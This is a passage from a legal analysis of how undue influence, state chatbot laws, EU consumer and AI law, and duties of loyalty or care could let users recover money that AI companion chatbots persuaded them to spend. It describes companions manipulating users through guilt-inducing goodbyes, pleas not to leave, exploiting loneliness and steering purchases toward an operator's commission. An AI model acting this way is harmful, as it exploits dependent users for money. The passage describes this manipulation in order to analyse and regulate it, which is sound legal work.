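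The easiest solution is to treat the program as a tool. Seng and Tan (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* that software is an instrument of whoever uses it. They compare it to a dog that its owner has trained to fetch beer from a shop. The owner has to pay for the beer because he is buying it through the dog. The drafters of an American model law on electronic transactions took the same view in 1999. On this approach, the companion's influence over the retired man is the operator's influence.

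Seng and Tan rely partly on the claim that software agents cannot solve a wide range of new tasks, which is no longer true of the leading AI models. But their conclusion does not depend on that claim, because even a highly capable program cannot hold money or owe a refund unless the law gives it legal personality.

Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, describe scholars who find the tool theory too crude. Lauren Henry Scholz suggests that an algorithm can become a "constructive agent" when it makes key decisions in place of humans. In law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf, and that person is usually bound only by acts within the agent's authority. Jeannie Paterson and Elise Bant warn that this could shield businesses from unexpected outcomes. If the retired man's companion invented a sales pitch that nobody at the company planned, the operator could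 say that the companion had exceeded its authority, an excuse it would not have if the companion were simply its tool.

The operator created the character and collects the money, so it would have a weak defence if it objected that the user trusted the character and had never heard of the company. Influence can come from a system as well as from a person. In *Allcard v Skinner*, Lindley attributed much of the pressure on Miss Allcard to her vows and the sisterhood's rules.

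### Impaired consent or exploitation

The tool theory explains whose influence it was, but not whether the operator must have done something wrong. Scholars disagree on the second question because they disagree about the doctrine's purpose.

Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin, in *On the Nature of Undue Influence* (1997), argue that undue influence concerns the claimant's excessive dependence, not wicked exploitation by the defendant. A court that accepts this theory asks whether the user was capable of an independent decision. It can apply the theory to AI agents fairly easily because it does not need to find bad intent in the program or the company. But the theory may cover few users. According to Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, the theory requires exceptionally impaired judgment, so someone who merely found the companion's advice convincing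 would not qualify.

*Ill-Gotten Contracts in New Zealand* (Bigwood, 2011) focuses instead on the stronger party, describing the wrong as "victimisation", an unconscientious use of power over someone else. This includes passively accepting a benefit in unconscionable circumstances, so the recipient need not have applied any pressure. But someone must have behaved badly, and since a program has no conscience, the user would have to show that the operator did.

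That may be difficult if no employee read the conversation. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Cheong and Zou discuss. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading software sold at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Most of the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or should have known between writing the software and the trades. They found he had not known of the other traders' mistake, so the trades stood. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have understood from the circumstances.

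The majority's test would often protect an operator, because its engineers may know a great deal about users in general but nothing about the retired man. But the majority was considering software that does exactly what its programmer specified. That does not describe chatbots well, so Mance's approach suits them better. A court could ask whether an honest salesperson who had read the whole conversation would have felt free to take the $2,000. The operator would then get no advantage from using software in place of staff who might notice a customer's distress.

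An operator can also exploit users without intending to. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at a goal by means chosen for a purpose other than showing people reasons. Suppose an operator tests thousands of messages and keeps the ones that sell most. If messages about loneliness sell best to lonely people, the operator will end up exploiting loneliness even if nobody decided to. Cardiff University's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) calls such influence unintentional but not accidental. Bigwood's theory could probably cover an operator that saw these results and carried on, but it is harder to apply to one that never looked at them.

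English courts have not chosen consistently between the two theories. *Taking the "Undue" Out of Presumed Undue Influence?*, a commentary on *Hammond*, argues that the House of Lords clearly favoured the exploitation theory in *Etridge*, while the Court of Appeal reasoned differently a year later. *Defendant Sided Unjust Factors* calls the choice misleading because the doctrine is concerned with both. *Nature Resorts*, the most recent of these authorities, is the most helpful to users. The judges defined undue influence by the lack of free judgment and added that it does not require a civil wrong. A court that followed the decision could order an operator to repay a dependent user without blaming anyone.

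### Four proposals for algorithms

Legal scholars have considered whether undue influence could apply to algorithms for several years. Oxford Law Blogs (2018) suggested the doctrine as one possible limit on enforcing algorithmic contracts against consumers. Later writers disagree mainly about how to handle the doctrine's requirement of a relationship.

Faraoni thinks the requirement makes the doctrine useless against what he calls computational manipulation, in which software finds a person's weak points and uses them to steer that person unnoticed. In his example, a father who distrusts pills has trouble sleeping. A company that sells sleeping pills learns this from his smartwatch and his posts. It shows him true news stories about babies hurt in accidents involving tired parents, and then an advert saying a man must be strong to protect his family. He buys the pills at a fair price.

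Faraoni gives three reasons why undue influence would not help this man. The man does not perceive the manipulation, so he has no relationship with the company. The relationships in earlier cases were all between humans. An ordinary purchase does not call for explanation.

The first reason holds for the sleeping pills but not for companion chatbots, whose users know they are in a conversation and may confide in the chatbot for months. The second describes past cases rather than a rule, since Lord Nicholls said that the relevant relationships are infinitely various. Only the third applies fully to companion chatbots, where most payments are small.

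Faraoni would solve the problem by making a buyer's motive relevant to consent, so that a contract would be invalid if computational manipulation had produced the motive. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (Faraoni, 2026) returns to the question for England, where the EU's ban on some AI manipulation does not apply. Faraoni's proposal would protect people who make small purchases, but a judge would have to work out where a buyer's wish came from. Advertising, friends and habit also create motives, and the father in the example really did want to sleep.

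Hila Keren would widen the doctrine of undue influence. In a 2022 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, she discusses work by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz on dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. In two large experiments, dark patterns were very effective. Subtle ones worked best because aggressive ones provoked a backlash, and less educated people were more susceptible. Luguri and Strahilevitz called undue influence the most promising contract doctrine for limiting dark patterns, but admitted that this use would extend the doctrine, since a website and its visitor are usually strangers.

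Keren (2023) welcomes the extension, arguing in *The Unbearable Narrowness of Undue Influence* that the doctrine should suppress every form of contractual manipulation. The paper criticises courts for helping only extremely vulnerable people, because everyone has weaknesses that software can exploit. That is a fair criticism of some accounts of the doctrine, though Mr Bundy won by showing that he trusted his bank, not that anything was wrong with his mind. Dropping the requirement of a relationship would cause more trouble, because the relationship is the main thing that separates undue influence from ordinary selling. If everyone counts as vulnerable, a judge cannot use vulnerability to decide which sales to undo.

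Marco Rizzi and Natalie Skead keep the requirement of a relationship but look for it in people's reliance on software. In their 2020 article in the Journal of Equity, they argue that algorithms seem trustworthy, so people who rely on them may stop making informed and independent decisions. They suggest that undue influence, at least in Australia, could deal with some of these cases alongside regulation. This requires less change to the law than Keren's proposal. Its weakness is that people can rely on software without expecting loyalty from it. A driver who follows a navigation app into a traffic jam was relying on it only for accurate directions. The argument is strongest when the same agent gives personal advice and sells something.

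Tjong Tjin Tai (2023), in *Contract Law and Persuasive Design*, asks why the law lets sellers influence buyers at all. Contract law presumes free choice and tolerates ordinary sales skills, but it has little theory about where the limit lies. Tjong Tjin Tai suggests that structural influence, which is built into the design, may need stronger regulation, unlike traditional sales techniques. The distinction is useful because a change to an AI companion's instructions affects every user at once, whereas a shop assistant affects one customer at a time. But this difference in scale is a better reason to regulate the design than to undo one user's purchase.

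None of these extensions is strictly necessary for companion chatbots, because a user who can prove a relationship of trust and a large, unusual payment already meets the existing test.

### Who answers in four arrangements

When the operator sells its own product, as with the lifetime plan, it both exerts the influence and receives the money, so the user can claim against it directly. This holds even if another company built the underlying AI model, because the user contracted with the operator.

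The claim becomes harder when the user pays a merchant. Under the rule in *Nature Resorts*, a person can undo a transaction with a third party if the third party had notice of the undue influence or if the influencer was acting as the third party's agent in procuring the transaction.

In *Nature Resorts*, Patrick Dankou's company mortgaged its 148-acre estate in Tobago so that two buyers could borrow $1.925 million towards the price of most of his shares. The buyers repaid nothing. When the bank tried to sell the estate, the company claimed that Mr Dankou had signed under the influence of a lawyer, Richard Wheeler. The bank had hired Mr Wheeler to prepare the mortgage, and Mr Dankou and the buyers had instructed him on the share transfers. The claim failed, partly because Mr Dankou was an experienced businessman who would have understood the deal. The judges also said that an ordinary commercial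 transaction between a businessperson and a third party will rarely call for explanation just because it turns out badly.

In case C, the merchant was an insurer, which paid the operator a $180 commission on a $1,200 policy. The commission is evidence that the operator was selling for the insurer, but not proof, because insurance brokers commonly take commission from insurers while acting for the customer. A court would look at the contract between the two companies and at who wrote the assistant's sales instructions. If the insurer had supplied those instructions, it could hardly deny that the operator was acting for it. A Sponsored Agent is a clearer case because the merchant pays for the conversation itself.

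A merchant could also have notice of the influence. If an operator offered advertisers access to its "most attached users", a merchant that bought it would have trouble claiming ignorance. The fixed rule that puts lenders on inquiry would not help the user.

In the third arrangement, the merchant has no link to the operator and doesn't know about the influence. A companion recommends a particular shop, and the user spends $3,000 there on camping equipment. The shop can keep the money because it gave value and had no reason to suspect undue influence. The user is also unlikely to recover the money from the operator by claiming undue influence, since the operator received none of it.

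Gifts are treated differently from sales, because English courts have held since *Bridgeman v Green* in the 1750s that an innocent person cannot keep a gift that someone else's undue influence produced. If the companion had persuaded the user to give the $3,000 to an animal shelter, the shelter might have to return it even though it had never heard of the companion. The shelter would lose only a windfall, while the shop would lose equipment or its normal profit if the sale were undone, so the distinction is less harsh on the shelter than it seems.

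In the last arrangement, a fraudster runs the agent. The user can undo the payment on the ground of fraud, without also proving undue influence. The problem is finding the fraudster and the money. If he has given some of it to a relative, the user may be able to recover it under the same principle that applies to a gift. If he has used it to buy a car from an honest dealer, the dealer keeps the money. A platform that carried the fraudster's advert received its fee from him, not from the user, so undue influence gives the user no obvious claim against the platform. The same is generally true of a bank that only sent the payment.

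### How much the user gets back

The remedy reverses the transaction rather than punishing the operator. In case A, the user would hand back the investment and recover her $24,000, less any income the investment had paid her, even if it was worth only $12,000 by then.

A user cannot return a conversation or any other service, so the court has to put a monetary value on what the user received. In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency* (1985), the Court of Appeal set aside contracts that a young, unknown singer had signed with his manager's companies. The companies had to hand over their profits, but the court allowed them reasonable pay for their work, including some profit.

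If the retired man cancelled the lifetime plan after six months, and comparable service cost $79.99 a year, he would have received about $40 worth of service. His refund would be about $1,960.

In case C, the user received a year's cover that he could have bought for $900, so he would recover about $300 from the insurer. Whether the operator had to give up its $180 would depend on its agreement with the insurer or on another legal rule, such as a duty of loyalty to the user.

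Case B is the most difficult. The user spent $2,700 on images and voice messages that nobody else sells, and the operator will argue that each was worth the $9 the user paid. If a court accepted that argument, the user would get no refund, however dependent he was. A court could instead look at what similar services charge. If a rival offered comparable images and messages for $90 a year, he would get back about $2,610. He would then have paid very little for messages he may have enjoyed at the time, but the operator chose to sell them to a person who could not freely refuse.

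### Delay and money already spent

According to Faraoni, a person who made a contract under undue influence can lose the right to undo it by expressly confirming the contract, leading the other party to rely on it, or waiting so long that the delay shows acceptance.

*Allcard v Skinner* is the main authority on delay. The Court of Appeal thought that when Miss Allcard left the sisterhood in 1879, she could have recovered whatever property Miss Skinner still held. She could not have recovered what the sisterhood had spent on its work while she was a member, because she had shared in that work. Lindley and Bowen thought she had since waited too long to recover anything. Lindley thought the delay barred her claim even if she had not known exactly what her rights were, because she had deliberately chosen not to find out. Cotton disagreed and would have let her recover the stock that Miss Skinner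 still held.

The Spectator reported that the donor's first Catholic spiritual director had dissuaded her from asking for the money back, which casts some doubt on the majority's decision. She may have exchanged one adviser's influence for another's, in which case her silence was weaker evidence that she had chosen to let the gift stand.

For users of AI agents, the important date is when the influence ends. If the retired man still talks to his companion every evening, his failure to complain is weak evidence that he accepts the purchase, particularly if the companion has reassured him about it. Once he has stopped depending on the companion and learned that he may have a claim, he should act quickly. If he renews the plan at that point, the operator can argue that he has confirmed the purchase.

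The rule about spent money should rarely help an operator. A company that uses the retired man's $2,000 to pay for computing has spent it on its own business, not on a purpose it shared with him. The rule might help if a user donated to keep a companion service free for others and then watched the company spend the money on that.

### Arbitration, small claims and heirs

Many users would not reach a judge. If the operator's terms require private arbitration, an American user may have to argue undue influence before an arbitrator. The US Supreme Court held in *Prima Paint v. Flood & Conklin* (1967) that an arbitrator normally decides whether fraud induced a contract, unless the complaint is about the arbitration clause itself. The same reasoning would cover most claims of undue influence. In Britain, the Arbitration Act 1996 treats such clauses as unfair to consumers in claims for £5,000 or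 less, which would include the retired man's.

He could then use the small claims procedure, which in England generally covers claims up to £10,000. It is cheap, but the winner usually cannot recover lawyers' fees, so he would probably have to present the case himself. Users could share the cost through a group claim, but each would still have to prove their own trust and payment. A group claim would work best when many users had received the same sales script.

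Heirs often bring claims of undue influence because the person who made the payment has died or never saw anything wrong, and they start with much less evidence. In the St Lucia case about Austin Jude's land, two daughters challenged transfers to their brother. According to the Privy Council, the judge did not believe one daughter's evidence that their father had dictated to her a letter revoking the other side's power of attorney. Mr Jude died in 2007 and a daughter sued in 2009, but the trial judgment came only in 2017 and the final appeal in 2024.

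A conversation log could spare heirs some of this, but only if the operator had kept it and would release it to them.

The terms of service may also create a problem. *Abuse of Contract* (Cherry, 2026) describes online terms written to cover relatives of the customer who opened the account. An arbitration clause that bound a user who has died would normally also bind an executor suing on the user's behalf, but a daughter with a claim of her own has a better argument that she never agreed to it.

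## Choosing between undue influence and other legal rules

A user can claim undue influence only after paying, and each user has to prove their own trust in the agent or dependence on it. Legislators can instead ban a sales technique before anyone loses money. American states have begun to do this for companion chatbots, but mostly to protect children, so their laws would do little for the retired man with the $2,000 lifetime plan. European consumer law covers adults but focuses on pressure. Several scholars want broader duties for operators.

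### Washington's list of manipulative techniques

Washington's House Bill 2225 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent its companion chatbot from using "manipulative engagement techniques" on minors. These are techniques that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The bill gives eight examples:

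- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partnership
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for support
- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
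- discouraging breaks
- asking for gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"

The fourth example closely matches the guilt-inducing goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. California's definition of undue influence also includes isolation and secrecy among its tactics.

Suppose an AI companion tells a 15-year-old that it will drift away from her unless she buys it a $5 virtual necklace. She would not have to prove that she trusted the companion, and no judge would ask whether the $5 purchase calls for explanation. The operator's main defence would be that it had taken reasonable measures to prevent such messages.

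The retired man could receive the same message and have no claim under this part of the bill, which applies only if the operator knows that the user is under 18 or directs the chatbot at minors. For adults, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, and must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human. Those rules might have helped Mr Wongbandue, but they do little to protect a user who already knows that the chatbot is software.

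The wording about money will also cause arguments. When a free user runs out of messages, a notice that he must subscribe to continue is literally true, since the relationship does depend on payment. A plain billing notice probably isn't a manipulative technique, but it probably becomes one if the companion delivers it with a plea not to be left alone. If the companion only says that the user would love the premium plan, it has not framed the purchase as necessary, however much he depends on the companion.

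A good reason not to apply the whole list to adults is that many of them pay for a companion because they want a simulated romance, and a ban on romantic bonds would take away the product they chose. That reason does not apply to the last example, because a legislature could forbid companions to present spending as necessary to keep a relationship and still let adults have the relationship.

Users can sue over violations through Washington's Consumer Protection Act. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), a court can award actual damages, triple them, order the operator to stop, and make it pay the user's legal fees, but the law sets no minimum award. The girl with the necklace would therefore recover about $15 at most, and few families would sue for that even with their fees covered.

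An adult could try a claim under the Consumer Protection Act's general ban on unfair practices. The operator would reply that the legislature considered this technique and chose to ban it only for minors.

### Laws in other states and China

Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). These laws impose a few duties that protect everyone, usually to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who mention self-harm, but their rules on manipulation protect minors.

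The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) has almost the same example about gifts and purchases as Washington's law, but it requires that the technique be "intended to extend interaction" with the chatbot. An operator could argue that a request for money was intended to raise money, not to keep the child talking. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule.

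The same act has a more useful rule for adults. Since October 1, 2026, a company selling an AI subscription in Connecticut has had to give the customer written notice of the key terms and obtain written acceptance before collecting any fee. The notice must disclose whether the company can limit or remove features later. This matters to buyers of a "lifetime" plan, which is worth much less if the operator can remove the companion's memory next year.

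California's first companion chatbot law, *SB 243*, requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled, and to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law for children on September 10, 2026 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to *A Victory for Children*, a California State Senate release by the bill's three authors, operators are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against emotionally manipulative outputs that foster reliance and isolation. The release also describes strict limits on targeted advertising to children in chats and a default limit on how much a chatbot remembers about a child. The memory limit affects how companions make money, since Replika's paid plan sells "full memory".

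New York already required notices every three hours for users of all ages. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for minors, effective January 1 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The list of twelve features in the June version of the bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), doesn't mention purchases, but it includes emotional appeals and the use of personal information that the user disclosed more than 12 hours earlier. A companion chatbot that reminded a grieving teenager of last week's conversation while selling her something could violate both restrictions.

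New York's method of enforcement has an advantage over a private claim because an attorney general can recover many small payments in one case and is not bound by an arbitration clause that a user accepted. In the June version, the attorney general can ask a court to order restitution of money obtained through a violation, and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The drawback is that the prohibition is vague. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

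Oregon's law, also in force from January 1, 2027, requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. It applies when the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor, a lower standard than Washington's, which requires the operator to know. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that users can sue for statutory damages, fixed sums that do not depend on proving a loss. Users with small losses therefore have more reason to sue.

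But Oregon defines a companion more narrowly than Washington or California. The system must remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). The law also exempts software that operates only for purposes such as customer service or financial services. The insurance assistant in case C could fall outside the law even if the user were 16.

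One of two proposals to extend protection to adults is a bill in the Illinois General Assembly that would prohibit manipulative engagement features unless an adult user specifically turned them on. Adults who want an intense companion could still have one, but the companion might persuade a lonely user to change the setting, so users should have to change it outside the chat.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft prohibited providers from inducing users of any age to make unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". It also required providers to help older users name an emergency contact, much as American brokerages ask for a trusted contact. The first rule would cover the retired man without proof of a special relationship or a large payment. Its weakness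 is the word "unreasonable", which could let an official challenge any purchase he considers foolish.

### Pressure and significant harm in EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 uses the term undue influence, but English judges define it differently. Under the Directive, a trader uses undue influence by exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The trader need not use or threaten force. The practice is unlawful if it is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice and lead them to make a decision they otherwise would not.

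This definition fits an AI companion that pleads with its user to subscribe. The blurred images and "No you can't leave me" messages that Claire Boine received from Replika could well meet it, and no one would have to show that the subscription was expensive. Courts applying the directive must also consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement, such as a bereavement.

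The directive's test is less suitable for the polite companion because, unlike the presumption in *Allcard v Skinner*, it requires pressure. A regulator would have to argue that the relationship was itself a position of power and that an affectionate recommendation applied pressure. The test also refers to the average consumer, so an operator can argue that most people would have ignored the message. The directive partly addresses this by using the average member of a vulnerable group when a practice foreseeably affects that group, but it describes vulnerability in terms of age, infirmity and credulity, none of which fits a healthy, lonely 40-year-old well.

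Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, bans two kinds of manipulation. The first uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The second exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

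A distorting effect is enough, even if the operator did not intend it. That helps against a company whose sales tests happened to select messages that work on lonely people. The harm can be financial and, under the act's preamble, harm from exploiting vulnerable people can accumulate over time. A regulator could therefore add up the 300 purchases of $9 in case B. It is uncertain whether the $2,700 total is significant for someone earning $30,000 a year, and $80 for a Replika subscription almost certainly isn't. The threshold therefore excludes many of the same payments as the English requirement that a transaction call for explanation.

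| Rule | What someone must prove | Who can act | When it works | Adults? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of undue influence | Trust or dependence, and a payment that calls for explanation | The user or their estate | After the payment | Yes |
| Washington's rule on techniques | A user the operator knew was a minor, or a chatbot aimed at minors, and no reasonable measures against the technique | A user who lost money, or the attorney general | Before or after | No |
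| EU consumer directive | Exploitation of power to apply pressure, and a likely effect on the decision | Regulators, consumer bodies and consumers | Before or after | Yes |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Manipulation or exploitation of a listed vulnerability, distorted behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm | Regulators | Before or after | Yes |

Fines under Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but the article does not itself give the user a refund. The consumer directive entitles consumers to remedies, which can include a lower price or the end of the contract.

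The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to fill gaps in consumer law, and its work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Commission's consultation covered manipulative interfaces, addictive design, unfair personalisation and subscriptions. The European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on a text, so users cannot rely on the Act yet. Users of AI agents would benefit most from an added rule that shifts the burden of proof to the operator when its AI companion sells something to a user who confides in it, because the operator holds the records.

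### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary is someone who must by law act with loyalty and care towards a person who relies on them, as a lawyer must towards a client. If such a duty applied in case C, the user could complain that his assistant had put its operator's commission ahead of his interests, without having to show that the policy's price was suspicious. A court could also make the operator give up its $180 commission.

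Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, describe two justifications for fiduciary duties. One is that the client has entrusted the fiduciary with power over their affairs. The other is that no contract can specify in advance everything a good adviser should do, so a court reviews the adviser's conduct afterwards. Both apply to an AI agent, since a user cannot write instructions against every way it might steer a purchase. An agent trained to increase ad clicks can even learn to obtain uninformed consent without anyone designing it to.

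Benthall and Shekman explain that American courts sometimes impose a fiduciary duty outside the established professions, when someone cultivates trust, claims expertise and gives advice to a person who relies on it completely. This is close to a confidential relationship, so a user with enough evidence to claim either undue influence or breach of fiduciary duty may have enough to claim both.

The UK Supreme Court was much stricter about when a duty of loyalty arises in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025). Car dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commission from the lenders. The court held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because a dealer selling a car is plainly looking after its own interests. One customer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission equalled 55% of the total charge for his loan. An operator could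 compare its shopping assistant to the car dealer, but the comparison is weaker if the operator advertises the assistant as working for the user.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes that legislators place a duty on companies that design conversational agents to act as advisers. If a platform took money from payday lenders, its agent would have to disclose this when a user asked about a small-business loan. If the conflict was serious enough, the agent could refuse to answer. Disclosure would be required if a reasonable person would consider the agent compromised.

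The paper answers three objections to a duty of loyalty. The first is that a tool cannot owe loyalty, and the paper replies that the company can. The second is that the duty is impractical, and the paper points to law firms and medical offices, which manage to comply. The third is that a loyal agent would become a nanny, refusing to recommend a vape to an adult who wants one. The paper answers that an adviser can warn people and still let them decide, though it admits that drawing the line will be hard.

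A more serious problem, at least for companions, is that the operator is also the seller. Loyalty is compatible with an agreed fee, but hard to reconcile with a companion recommending its own operator's $2,000 plan, because the user's interest may be to keep his money. Disclosure by the companion could add to the pressure on the user, as the advisers' disclosures did in the lottery experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain. A strict duty would have to bar the companion from selling and leave the offer to a separate page. That rule would be reasonable, but it would cost money. Benthall and Shekman note that a loyal adviser is expected to charge more to make up for the opportunities it gives up, so a free assistant funded by commissions might have to start charging.

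### A general duty of care

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) compares the New York and California laws of 2025 with an Australian safety code and OpenAI's own policies. It sorts the measures into "locks and blocks" (such as age checks and content filters), measures aimed at unhealthy relationships, and ways of holding companies to account. Australia was strongest on accountability, with written risk assessments, a complaints system and annual reports to a regulator. But the code's risk assessments concentrate on exposure to pornography and self-harm material, so they would not reveal that a widower had started spending $400 a month.

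The paper's proposed remedy is an open-ended duty on companion providers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. In case B, the operator could see all 300 purchases. Under this duty, a regulator could ask why the operator did nothing, whether or not it had noticed the pattern, and nobody would have to decide whether the user made each $9 payment freely.

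Companies would object that they could not tell in advance what the duty required. Fraser and colleagues take this objection seriously because similar pressure in Britain turned a broad duty of care for online platforms into a set of specific rules that protect companies that follow them. They want specific guidance to supplement the general duty, not replace it, and suggest that familiar legal ideas such as reasonableness could limit the duty's scope.

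That does not fully answer the objection, because judges know roughly how careful drivers behave, but there is no settled practice for how much affection a chatbot may show before it offers an upgrade. Caution can also hurt people. Some users reported a sense of loss when OpenAI and Replika reduced emotional features. A duty of care would work better if a regulator first set specific expectations about money, such as spending caps and a ban on offers during a crisis, and courts applied the general standard only to conduct that nobody had foreseen.

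### Family law and product liability

The law on prenuptial agreements illustrates what Clare Huntington's argument from family law could offer. In *Thorne v Kennedy*, the Australian High Court set aside agreements that a woman had signed shortly before and after her wedding, against her own solicitor's advice. The case shows that courts can value a close relationship and still distrust a bargain made within it, and they should take the same approach when a user loves his AI companion.

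Family law is a less helpful source of rules. It deals with two people who both have needs and may owe each other support, and much of it concerns children or the division of property after a separation. An AI companion has no property to divide, and its operator has the same "relationship" with millions of customers. Huntington's approach is more useful for arguing that companions should be regulated than for deciding whether one user should get $2,000 back.

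Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero proposes using product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product. A court would examine the AI companion's design instead of one user's relationship with it. A design that rewarded messages that exploit loneliness could count as a defect, even if no one at the company meant harm. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide to proceed, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed.

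Product liability, however, is poorly suited to recovering payments. In American law it generally compensates people for physical injury and damage to property other than the product, not for money lost on a disappointing purchase. A family whose son died can use it, but the companion user who spent $2,700 and suffered no other harm usually cannot. Legislators could remove this limit, but it exists to keep ordinary complaints about bad bargains in contract and consumer law.

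### What regulators have enforced

Regulators' cases against companion apps have mostly concerned privacy, children and deception. Italy's data protection authority stopped Replika from processing Italian users' data in February 2023, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Replika's owner, Luka, €5 million for using personal data without a proper legal basis, providing an inadequate privacy notice and having no age checks. The decision did not find that Replika had manipulated anyone into paying.

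In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies make money from user engagement. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but the answers could give the agency internal sales data that individual users lack.

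Kentucky's attorney general brought the first state lawsuit against a companion chatbot company, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. The allegation about adults matters more for payments, because these laws protect adults and can lead to refunds. But deception requires a misleading statement or omission, and a truthful companion chatbot may make neither.

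An older case comes closer to the sale of companionship. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission acted against JDI Dating, which ran 18 dating websites. New members received messages that appeared to come from interested people nearby, and had to pay to reply. The profiles were fake, and the company agreed to pay $616,165. Had the profiles been honestly labeled, the same facts would describe a companion app that sends a flirtatious message and charges the user to answer it. The agency's case depended on the company passing off fake profiles as real people, which a lawful companion app does not do.

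### Matching the rule to the payment

Undue influence is most useful for the $24,000 investment in case A. The sum is large enough to justify a lawsuit, and the court can order all of it returned. If the operator is acting as an investment adviser, the user may also be able to rely on the duties of loyalty that advisers already owe, and she would then not have to prove dependence.

The $9 purchases in case B call for a rule that applies before the user spends the money. Washington's ban on using the companion relationship to solicit purchases would be the best starting point if legislators extended it to adults, because an operator could test its companion's messages for such pitches before release. The ban would not cover purchases the user made without being asked, so a spending cap would still be necessary. In the unusual case where a user's purchases added up to a ruinous total, the user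 could still claim undue influence.

For the insurance policy in case C, a duty of loyalty fits better than a ban on emotional pitches or the presumption of undue influence, because the user's complaint is about the hidden commission and the conversation may not have been emotional at all. A narrower rule could require the assistant to disclose the commission and show comparable policies that carry none. That rule would be easier to enforce than a general duty to act in the user's best interests, and it would apply even to users who trust the assistant only a little.

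The ordinary $20 subscription in case D needs clear terms and an easy way to cancel, which general consumer law can supply.

The retired man's lifetime plan shows why no single rule is enough. If his AI companion told him that it would disappear unless he paid, Washington's ban would cover the sale if extended to adults. If the companion warmly recommended the plan and he could not refuse, the ban would not apply, and European regulators might find no pressure. Undue influence could still cover that sale if $2,000 was large enough, for a man of his means, to call for explanation.

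## Screening many users for undue influence automatically

Most claims begin with a complaint, and a user who trusts an AI agent may never complain. An operator, bank or regulator could instead use software to look for likely cases. One screen would flag payments that call for explanation, such as a purchase far above what the user normally spends. A second would then check only those users' conversations for signs of trust or dependence. A person would review the cases flagged by both screens.

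Screening software should start with users' payments, rather than with the relationship as a court would, because comparing payments takes little computation and doesn't require reading most users' conversations.

Suppose the retired man had paid $79.99 a year for his companion before he bought the $2,000 lifetime plan. The payment screen would flag the purchase because it cost 25 times what he usually spent on the app in a year. The conversation screen would find that he had followed the companion's advice about an electricity supplier and a savings account within an hour of receiving it. A reviewer could then contact him outside the chat, explain what he had bought and offer a refund, without having to decide whether a court would presume undue influence.

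### What each party can see

| | Bank | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the operator | Amount and date | Amount, date and what the user bought |
| Other payments | Those from accounts at that bank | Only those the agent arranged |
| Income and savings | Often a large part | Only what the user mentions |
| Conversations with the agent | No | Yes |
| The agent's sales instructions | No | Yes |

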